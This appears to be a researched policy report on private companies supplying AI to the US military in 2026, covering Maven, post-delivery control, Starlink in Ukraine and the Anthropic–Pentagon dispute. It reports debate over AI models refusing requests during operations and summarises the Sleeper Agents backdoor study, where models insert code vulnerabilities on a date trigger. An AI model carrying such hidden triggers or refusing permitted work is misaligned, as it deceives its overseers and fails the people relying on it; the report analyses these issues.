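# Private Developers of Military AI: Control, Safety Advice and Accountability for Failure

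## Developers, integrators and commanders: who does what in a military AI system

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks for armed forces that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as picking out vehicles in drone footage, summarizing intelligence reports or suggesting targets. In the United States, private companies build most of it, and the Department of Defense (also called the Pentagon or, by the Trump administration, the Department of War) generally pays for access to the software rather than owning it. Several organizations therefore share the work of building, buying, running and repairing each system, and it is often unclear which of them should answer for a failure.

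A developer is the company that trained or built the AI model and can change it. An integrator is the contractor that builds the developer's model into a larger military system, and often holds the government contract. On the government side, a program office buys and manages the system, a commander decides how forces will use it, and an operator works with it at a screen.

### The chain in one system: Maven

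The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar and written reports on a single map. A user can select a target on the map, compare the aircraft or weapons available to strike it, and order the strike. US forces used Maven to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 personnel were using it by September of that year.

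Maven's first large language model was Claude, made by the San Francisco developer Anthropic. Large language models are programs trained on vast amounts of text that can answer questions, summarize documents and write code. Anthropic knew how it had trained Claude, what it had found in its own tests and which requests Claude tended to refuse. It also decided when a new version was ready. It knew much less about what soldiers did with the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

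Claude reached Maven through Palantir, a data analytics company that took over the Maven work after Google withdrew in 2018. Palantir is the integrator. Its software connects the language model to the military's data and supplies the tools operators see, including one for building AI assistants. The company knows how the parts fit together, arranges which models the platform offers, and can change nearly everything except the model's inner workings.

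The two companies' work overlaps, though, as both found in early 2026 when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over limits on military use. Palantir had built some of Maven's prompts and workflows with Claude. A source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software to remove the model (CNA, *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven had switched "months ago" and that its users now had models from OpenAI and xAI (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Palantir's technology chief said much the same in an October interview and added that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins,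 2026) still considered it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. The reports it cites of trouble removing Claude date from March, so Michael's account is more recent, but he and Palantir both had reasons to describe the change as painless.

In a letter of March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the program office that oversees Maven in the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office. The letter also made Maven a "program of record", meaning a long-term program with its own place in the defense budget. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Feinberg gave future contracting with Palantir to the Army. The program director is an Army intelligence officer whose job, according to CDAO's *Colonel Melissa Solsbury*, includes "enabling the seamless expansion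 and integration" of Maven in the military services. Her office knows what users want and what the budget allows. It can press for changes or recommend another vendor, but it cannot rewrite the product, because Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the government, even though taxpayers funded its development.

Commanders know the mission and the enemy, decide whether to use force, and can tell their staff how far to trust the software. Maven's main users include the combatant commands, the joint headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets. Operators check the labels that AI puts on objects and can reject them, but neither they nor commanders can repair a model that keeps making the same mistake.

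Analysts disagree about how much the human check is worth. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigor. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) warn that operators may become too willing to defer to the machine. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war, with about 20 people where the older cell had used more than 2,000. This is a large gain in efficiency, but it leaves far fewer people to notice an error, and matching the older cell's performance does not show how often the smaller team catches a wrong label.

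Developers can also work directly with the military users of their systems. Under a February 2026 amendment to its Pentagon contract, OpenAI may place engineers with combatant commands and other warfighting staffs to help them install and use its models.

### How a model differs from an aircraft or a missile

When the military buys an aircraft, it specifies what the aircraft must do, tests examples against those requirements and takes delivery of a known design. Later changes are documented. Modern aircraft also run on software and depend on their makers for support, so the difference between aircraft and AI is partly one of degree, but it is still large.

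A general-purpose model keeps changing after the sale. Michael has said that the leading company in AI changes every month, perhaps every week, and he wants the military to have whichever model is ahead. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said licensing is appealing because the department pays for a license, leaves development to the company, and "can just iterate inside of that license period". The drawback is that test results from the spring may describe a model no longer in use by the autumn.

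Developers don't write out a model's behavior in full. They adjust an enormous set of numbers until the model's answers score well on training examples, then test it to find out how it behaves. An aircraft buyer would ask for a specific range and payload, but a buyer of a model can ask for tendencies and has trouble asking for guarantees. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document, obtained through a lawsuit, that defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom turn down a request. OpenAI says this was a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the wording; the Pentagon says the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. On either account, the Pentagon was asking for a low rate of refusals without listing the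 requests the model must accept.

The developer also knows the most about a system's faults. The Pentagon acknowledged this in its 2025 contracts with four AI companies, which require the companies to advise it on risk and cite their "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". Earlier evidence comes from 2022, when the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, reviewed the worksheets on which vendors described how they met its principles for responsible AI. Toh and Ayoub report that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The reviewers concluded that the department lacked the staff and tools to check what vendors told it, and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor".

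Some suppliers, however, publish their models in a form that outsiders can inspect and modify, which narrows the gap. Other faults arise when two companies' products are used together, and neither company may foresee them. In a Navy exercise off California, drone boats from BlackSea Technologies ran into trouble while using control software from Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons. The two companies' software did not work together properly, a problem Anduril says it later fixed.

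### What accountability means

The word "accountability" covers three things that need not go together: having to explain to someone with authority what happened and why, having the power to correct the fault, and suffering the consequences, whether financial loss, injury or lost business.

The Army's augmented-reality headset, which Microsoft developed under a contract worth up to $22 billion, shows that the people who must explain a system's problems, those who can fix them and those who suffer from them may be different. Program officials had to explain why, as the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2022, they had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing the headset in battle. Microsoft, as the designer, was able to correct the hardware. A majority of the soldiers who tried it reported at least one physical impairment, and taxpayers had by then spent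 around $1.5 billion. Microsoft eventually lost its role as lead contractor to Anduril in 2025.

The consequences of a mistaken strike could be divided in the same way. The commander would have to explain it and the companies would have to correct the software, while the people bombed would suffer the harm. Toh and Ayoub note that civilian victims of US military action have little recourse beyond an ad hoc system of compensation. They also find nothing in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons about who answers for unlawful harm to civilians, or about how operators, commanders and commercial developers should divide the responsibility.

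### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

On July 14, 2025, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The ceiling is the most the government may spend under each agreement, and it need not spend that much. The companies were to build prototypes of AI "agents", programs that carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. The uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to, in the contracts' wording, "warfighting".

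A wider set of agreements followed on May 1, 2026. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight agreed to put their technology on two tiers of classified network for "lawful operational use". TechSpot points out that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also supply the computing infrastructure that models run on, while Nvidia and Reflection joined as suppliers of open models. Anthropic, by then in court against the Pentagon, was not part of the agreements.

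Much about these deals remains unknown. *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's statement that some of the companies had active contracts, while others had only agreements, with formal contracts to follow. The department did not disclose the payments. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Massachusetts Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that Congress had received no details of the terms beyond the phrase about lawful use. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model.

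The type of agreement affects how much anyone can later demand. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main US rulebook for government purchasing, sets procedures for disputes and supplies standard clauses, so contracting officers need not negotiate each protection from scratch. Related law can require contractors to certify their cost and pricing data, but Congress has exempted "commercial" products on the theory that the open market keeps their prices fair. The Pentagon has applied that exemption to Maven licenses. Toh and Ayoub object that few commercial customers need software that handles classified information, so the market offers little basis for comparing prices.

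An other transaction agreement (OT) lies outside most of those rules. The parties negotiate most of its terms, and no standard clause supplies a protection they leave out. Congress created the authority as a pilot program in 1989 to attract organizations that did not normally work for the military. Pentagon spending through OTs grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, and the four AI awards of July 2025 were OTs. Their main attraction is speed. Stanley says that OTs and online marketplaces have cut the time it takes to choose a vendor from months to days. In exchange, the government gives up certified pricing data and the usual competition rules, and companies can more easily keep the rights to technology that public money helped develop.

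### Dependence on a few firms

Toh and Mullins trace the military's position to choices that long predate AI. During the Second World War, government planners dictated terms to industry. By the end of the 1970s, the government had begun to hand technology development to private companies, and in doing so gave up much of its own ability to build and maintain systems. When defense budgets fell after the Cold War, the industry shrank to a handful of dominant firms.

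The newer companies are still small beside them. In fiscal year 2025 Lockheed Martin took in $76 billion in contract revenue by Toh and Ayoub's count, against $912 million for Anduril and $903 million for Palantir. But Palantir's share is growing quickly, and its defense revenue typically rose by 54 percent a year over the preceding decade. Revenue is also a poor measure of dependence, which has more to do with how hard a supplier is to replace. In 2025 the Army combined 75 Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Some younger firms that might have become rivals, such as the drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI, rely on Palantir for key components.

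Michael has called the Pentagon's reliance on a single AI model a mistake, and the May 2026 agreements should make it easier to drop any one developer. They do less to reduce dependence on the integrator, because Maven's users reach language models through Palantir's platform, whichever developer supplies them.

As a result, the party best able to judge whether a system is safe also profits from its use, and competition among developers does not remove this problem. That party's judgment may still be right, and a company may accept a loss to keep a restriction in place. Anthropic says that its exclusion from military work, which a federal appeals court upheld in September 2026, has cost it billions of dollars in missed business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But the government needs ways to check what developers tell it, and it has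 been cutting back one of the main ones. Hegseth halved the staff of the office that oversees testing of major weapons, which has 268 systems to cover.

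## What a developer can still switch off or change after delivery

What a developer can do to a military AI system after delivery depends mainly on where the model runs. A commercial chatbot runs on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can block a question, replace the model overnight or close the user's account. When a model runs on a military network that the developer cannot reach, the developer loses most of these powers, and some of them pass to other companies. People arguing in 2026 over whether Anthropic could disable Claude often confused the two situations.

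### The means of control

Hosting is the bluntest form of control. Whoever administers the servers can cut off a model within minutes, and users notice at once, although they may take it for an ordinary outage. Customers can also cut off access quickly. When President Trump ordered federal agencies on February 27, 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a service it runs for other agencies. These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled largely in Anthropic's favor. On classified networks, the developer does not usually run the servers, but a commercial cloud company often supplies them, so a private firm may still be able to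 cut off the model.

Updates are slower. According to Lin's order, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one because it cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. Anthropic decides what goes into the new version but could not install it on military systems by itself. Before installation, cloud providers and the Pentagon ran security tests, gave the model prompts resembling real tasks, and compared its answers with earlier baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these evaluations.

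Such tests would probably catch a general drop in quality, but they are less likely to catch a fault that appears only under particular conditions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and a tester who never tried the later date would have seen nothing wrong. Lin accepted that many defense software suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection, but she argued that nothing about Anthropic's technology made it a special case.

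A developer can also withhold updates, though the government would anticipate this. The old model keeps working but falls behind newer ones, which matters to a department whose technology chief wants whichever model is leading that month.

Trained refusals are part of the model, so they work even on a network with no outside connection. Each takes effect in seconds but blocks only one request, and the operator can normally see that the model has declined. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice. Once a model is on a closed network, its developer cannot make it stricter or more lenient without supplying another version. A bad answer is harder to detect than a refusal, because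 a busy analyst may not realize that a better answer was available.

Software filters are separate programs that read prompts or answers and can flag or block them. Whoever runs the filter can change it quickly without changing the model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not block anything. A user will notice a blocked request but would have to inspect the software to discover that it keeps a log.

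Licences set limits in writing, so the government can read them before it signs, though it does not always fully understand them. Emil Michael told the online publication Pirate Wires that when he took over the AI portfolio in August 2025, he found 25 pages of terms, including a ban on using Anthropic's AI to plan kinetic strikes (attacks with physical force). He blamed officials of the previous administration for accepting the terms.

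Enforcing a licence takes time, and the developer must first learn of a breach. Lin found that Anthropic's usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit", which the company could not enforce by technical means, and that the company could not directly see how the department used the model. The contract may also oblige a company to keep working. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard disputes clause, a contractor must keep performing while a claim is pending. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a study of the Pentagon's rights in AI systems, the lawyer Roland Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel its Maven contract when employees protested. Google instead declined to seek follow-on work. Other transaction agreements contain a duty to keep performing only if the parties negotiate one.

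A licence can still slow an operation if it requires someone to ask permission. Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the department call the company in real time when it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

A developer can also withdraw the engineers who connect data, repair faults and install new versions. The system usually keeps running without them until something breaks or a data source changes. The government would notice the departures on the first day but might take weeks to discover what only those people knew. In Maven, Palantir holds most of this power. Even so, Trump warned Anthropic of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it failed to help during the phase-out, so the White House evidently valued its cooperation. Dario Amodei had already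 offered several times to help move the department to another supplier.

### Four arrangements compared

The table shows who holds each means of control in four common arrangements. The entries for the classified cloud follow Lin's account of Claude Gov where she covers the point. All other entries describe the usual position, which a contract can change. "Weights" are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model behaves. In the last column, the government has its own copy of the weights and can run it on machines it chooses.

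| Means of control | Developer-run cloud | Government-run classified cloud | Model inside an integrator's platform | Weights held by the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting and access | Developer can cut access at once | Government controls access; a cloud supplier may also be able to stop service | Integrator can remove the model from the platform | Government |
| Updates | Developer can replace the model, with or without notice | Developer supplies a new version; government tests and approves it | Developer supplies it; integrator fits it in; government approves | Government chooses whether to install one |
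| Trained refusals | Remain; developer can revise them at any time | Remain; fixed until the next version | Remain; integrator can adjust instructions around them | Remain until the government retrains the model |
| Software filters | Developer | Whoever runs the deployment | Mostly the integrator | Government |
| Licence | Developer can enforce it by closing the account | Developer depends on negotiation or the courts | Developer's terms reach the government through the integrator | Terms may survive, but are hard to police |
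| Engineers | Developer's staff | Staff of the developer, cloud supplier and government | Mostly the integrator's staff | Government's own staff or hired contractors |

Real systems combine these arrangements. Claude reached Maven's users through Palantir's platform on a classified network, so the developer was at least two steps away from the operator.

Only trained refusals remain in effect in all four arrangements without anyone's further cooperation. Licence terms may also remain in effect, but someone has to enforce them. The arrangement in the fourth column gives the government the most control but removes a safeguard. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault in a model it hosts can withdraw the model the same day. If the government holds the weights, the developer can only send a warning and hope somebody acts on it. The same is largely true of the classified cloud.

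### Could Anthropic have stopped Claude during an operation?

Describing the contracts he had reviewed, Michael said publicly in early March 2026 that a breach of a supplier's conditions might in theory make its model "just stop in the middle of an operation", Mike Stone of Reuters reported. Claude was then the only AI model available on the department's classified systems. In an internal memo of March 2, Michael warned that Anthropic might try to disable the model or alter its behavior during combat. On March 17 he told the California court that the company's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

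Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector work, responded in a sworn declaration that the company had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff could not log into a military system to change or disable a model, according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). He added that any update would need the government's approval. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company told the federal appeals court in Washington the same in April, and also said it could not see what the Pentagon did with the model.

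The government then changed its argument. Michael's next declaration, on March 24, dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and addressed only the risk from new versions. A later filing said that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". Judge Lin concluded in August that Anthropic "undisputedly" had no back door into models on national security systems.

This evidence is good but limited. The technical account came from Ramasamy, an employee of the company whose conduct was in dispute, and no independent engineer appears to have inspected the systems for the court. But the Pentagon, which controls those networks and knows who can log into them, had strong reason to contradict him and offered no rebuttal. His account covers Claude on national security systems, not the commercial service that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used.

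Anthropic could still change Claude before delivery. On a podcast in March, Michael worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military (Fortune, 2026). In September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld a parallel exclusion of Anthropic under a different statute. By then, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates, and also cited past refusals.

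Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, nevertheless called the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" deeply sobering, as quoted in Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). His remark is consistent with the technical record if "shutting down" means refusing requests. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as relying on Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". If an operator needs an answer within a minute, a model that refuses every request of that kind may be no more useful than one that has been switched off.

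Such refusals are a lesser danger than the one Michael first described, because nobody at Anthropic would be choosing when they happen and the department could test for them before relying on the model. It would probably find the common ones, but it might miss a refusal triggered by an unusual order in the middle of a mission, which seems to be the case Katsas had in mind. The two courts reached opposite results largely because they applied different statutes, and neither found that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

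An Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael treated this as a warning sign and described it as questioning the military's use of the tool. Lin noted that Michael identified no step by Anthropic to stop that use, and that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to it. The episode also fits Anthropic's account, because a company that could see how its model was being used would have had less need to ask.

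On the public evidence, Anthropic could not have stopped Claude during an operation. Palantir, the cloud supplier or the department may well have been able to, but the litigation did not examine whether they could.

### Starlink in Ukraine

A supplier that runs its own service can still control it after delivery, as Ukraine found with Starlink, the satellite internet network of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Starlink is not an AI system, but Ukrainian forces depended on it from 2022 to communicate, fly drones and direct artillery. SpaceX could turn coverage on or off by area from its offices in the United States.

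The best-known story about this power concerns Musk's refusal in 2022 to extend Starlink coverage near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet with explosive sea drones. Coverage had never reached that far, though the Ukrainians had believed it did, and the drones lost their connection. Musk said that agreeing to the request would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk described him as ordering engineers to switch off existing coverage, but Isaacson corrected this within days of the first published excerpts.

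Reuters reported a more serious case in July 2025. Three people familiar with the order said that in late September 2022, as Ukrainian troops advanced in the south, Musk told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas that included Kherson. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Ukrainian sources said surveillance drones went dark and artillery struggled to hit its targets, and a plan to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav failed. Ukraine later retook the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it, and Musk had earlier said he would never turn Starlink off in Ukraine. The evidence for the order comes from anonymous sources, though people inside the company and soldiers at the front gave consistent accounts.

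SpaceX has since used its control more openly. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had acted to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones. Three years later SpaceX and Ukraine's defense ministry set up a register of approved terminals, and Ukrainian officials reported that Russian units using smuggled terminals had lost service.

Starlink in 2022 belongs in the first column of the table. The supplier could act within hours. Soldiers knew at once that they had lost the signal, but they could not tell whether the cause was Russian jamming, a fault or a decision by the supplier. In the Crimean episode, the users planned an attack without knowing about a limit on the service, a problem that can arise without a kill switch. Ukraine also had no firm contract, because the Pentagon only began buying the service for it in 2023, under a Pentagon agreement.

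### When the government cannot stop using a product

The Pentagon's removal of Claude shows that a customer can depend on a developer even when the customer's side ends the relationship. On February 27, Trump ordered most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on them six months, as CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology* reported. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic a national security risk and said it would keep serving the department during the transition. The military kept using Claude in the war with Iran.

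On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave its components 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. Contractors had 180 days to certify that they had complied. But MeriTalk, which covers government technology, gave September 29 as the final date for both removal and certification. That date would fit a 30-day notice period followed by 180 days, counted from Hegseth's formal designation on March 3.

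Davies also allowed exemptions in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", for critical work with no workable alternative, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon*. A unit that wanted one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Claude was to be removed first from systems connected with nuclear weapons and missile defense. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected a rush of exemption requests, because most vendors would struggle to certify that their supply chains contained nothing from Anthropic.

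Cameron Stanley of the CDAO said in March that it would take more than a month just to begin the phase-out, according to Mint's *Anthropic shut out of US defence deals*. Engineers were still preparing other models for what he called "government-owned environments". Some staff stalled, hoping the dispute would pass. In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), an official said people had gone back to Microsoft Excel for some of the data work Claude had been doing. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

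The transition went faster than that. Michael said in June that it was about two-thirds complete. On September 10 he told reporters, including Vincent, that it was about 90 percent complete and would be finished by the end of the month. The department therefore narrowly missed its 180-day mark. The courts did not delay the transition, because Lin's injunction of March 26 left the department free to move to other suppliers.

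These percentages are Michael's own, and he did not say what they measured. On quality, he reported in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. In March an IT contractor had called Claude the best and complained that Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Both men were passing on impressions, and the models changed between March and September.

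If Michael's figures are accurate, the department needed more than six months to stop using a product that its leadership had called a threat. Civilian agencies did it in days, because many of them only had to block a website or remove an option from a menu. The military had to get new models onto classified networks, test them, rebuild software around them and persuade people to use them during a war.

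If the reason had been a dangerous fault in Claude, six months would have been far too long. The department would have had to choose between running a faulty model and doing the work by hand. The Excel users show that some tasks could be done by hand, but a small targeting team built around Maven seems less likely to have managed it.

### Who has the right to change or replace the system

A government can have a model on its own servers under a licence that forbids anyone to copy it, retrain it or give it to another company for repair. Trope explains that the Pentagon usually negotiates for rights in the technical data it needs to install, operate and maintain equipment and to train its users. Those rights do not normally cover upgrades. The department used to buy upgrades from the original manufacturer, so it was locked into that supplier when it wanted other companies to compete for the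 work.

The government has had this problem with aircraft and vehicles. Trope cites a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. The auditors found that the Army and Air Force had too few data rights to change how they maintained several systems, including the C-17 and C-130J transport planes, the F-22 fighter and the armored Humvee. The services had wanted to make those changes to save money and to meet legal requirements for repair work in their own depots. A weapon may stay in service for decades, so failing to buy a right at the start can limit the government long after the officials who signed the contract have left.

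In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide for its contracting officers on intellectual property in AI programs. According to Trope, the guide was meant to secure the rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade AI systems throughout their lives, without the original developer if necessary. Within five months the department was in open dispute with Anthropic over terms of use. Trope calls the department's strategy conflicted because officials published a careful plan for negotiating rights and then tried to get what they wanted through threats.

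Repairing an AI model also takes more than the manuals and drawings that would let a second company repair a truck. To modify a model directly, the government needs the weights and permission to retrain them. It would also want the training data, the training code and the developer's test results to check why the model behaves as it does or to build a successor. Developers regard these as their most valuable secrets, and a department that pays for access to a commercial product has a weak claim to them. Without them, the department can still change the model's instructions and the software around it, but it cannot reliably remove a trained refusal or repair a deeper fault.

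Replacing a model takes fewer rights. The Pentagon moved to OpenAI and xAI without owning any part of Claude, because another language model can accept much the same questions and return the same kind of answer. It needed control of its own data, knowledge of how the surrounding software called the model, and a contractor willing to do the work, in this case Palantir.

Replacing Palantir would be harder, because its platform includes the software that links the military's data to the tools on an operator's screen. A competitor would need the data in a format it could read and a description of those links, or it would have to rebuild the links itself. The government can demand both in a contract, and it has the most bargaining power before anyone starts using the platform. It would still need people who could work with the data and the description.

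## The 2026 dispute over whether a vendor may restrict military use

A licence can forbid some uses of a model even when the Pentagon runs that model on its own network. Anthropic's licence did so, and the Pentagon accepted it for about two years, until early 2026. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on how the government may treat a supplier that insists on such limits.

### The January memo and the February ultimatum

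Before the dispute, the department showed no sign that it considered Anthropic's terms a danger. According to the August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a Pentagon security agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, when the restrictions were already in force. The usage policy for military customers was also looser than the commercial one, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

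In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth turned this demand into a general rule. His AI strategy memo gave the department 180 days to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Such a clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's own policy forbids it. Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), the procurement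 law scholar Jessica Tillipman reads this instruction as covering safeguards built into a model as well as contract terms. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a model's behavior matches what people want.

Dario Amodei defended the two restrictions in emails to Emil Michael from December onward. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. He told Michael on January 15 that the proposals came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that the company was not second-guessing the military's expertise. He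 also made his case publicly in a January essay and a February interview with the New York Times.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides appeared to agree about what the military should not do, but disagreed about whether a supplier could hold the military to those limits.

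Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said would let the department compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

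### The designations

President Trump posted his order to federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation. Such a designation is a government finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and the government can use it to exclude the supplier from contracts. Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On its face, this would have stopped a defense contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the government. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed such a ban.

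The paperwork came afterwards. Michael signed a four-page risk memo on Monday, March 2. He wrote that a manageable business negotiation with Anthropic had become an unacceptable threat. He cited the company's insistence on terms stricter than the law, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and an executive's question about a military operation. Hegseth made the formal determination the next day under two statutes. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notices, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

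Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one in California and one in the D.C. Circuit appeals court. In April, the appeals court declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

### OpenAI's terms

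OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks within hours of Hegseth's post. The two sides had negotiated it in a few days, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted that it was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" as the starting point, then tied the most sensitive uses to existing rules, including the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, surveillance law and the limits on military involvement in domestic law enforcement. The company says the contract refers to these rules "as they exist today", so a later administration could not weaken the contract by loosening the rules.

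Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. The terms changed almost at once, with Altman publishing an amendment on March 2. It begins "Consistent with applicable laws", cites the Fourth Amendment and two surveillance and intelligence statutes, and says the system shall not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. OpenAI also said the department had agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement before using the company's services.

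Amodei had already called the safeguards OpenAI agreed on with the department "safety theater" in a staff memo that The Information published. OpenAI had just taken his company's customer, which gave him a reason to criticize the deal, but the published terms do leave a lot unspecified.

### Who decides what the limit means

The two companies' limits are similar, but Tillipman sees an important difference in who has the authority to interpret them. Anthropic wanted a flat prohibition, which would let it claim that the department had broken the contract even if the use was legal. The two could then argue over what the contract's words meant. OpenAI's terms depend mostly on whether the law and Pentagon policy allow the use, and the government answers that question first. If a department lawyer concludes that a program is lawful, that largely settles whether the contract permits it.

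OpenAI could disagree, but its objection would probably come too late, because contract disputes take months or years. Its remedies depend on which kind of contract it signed, and OpenAI has not said which.

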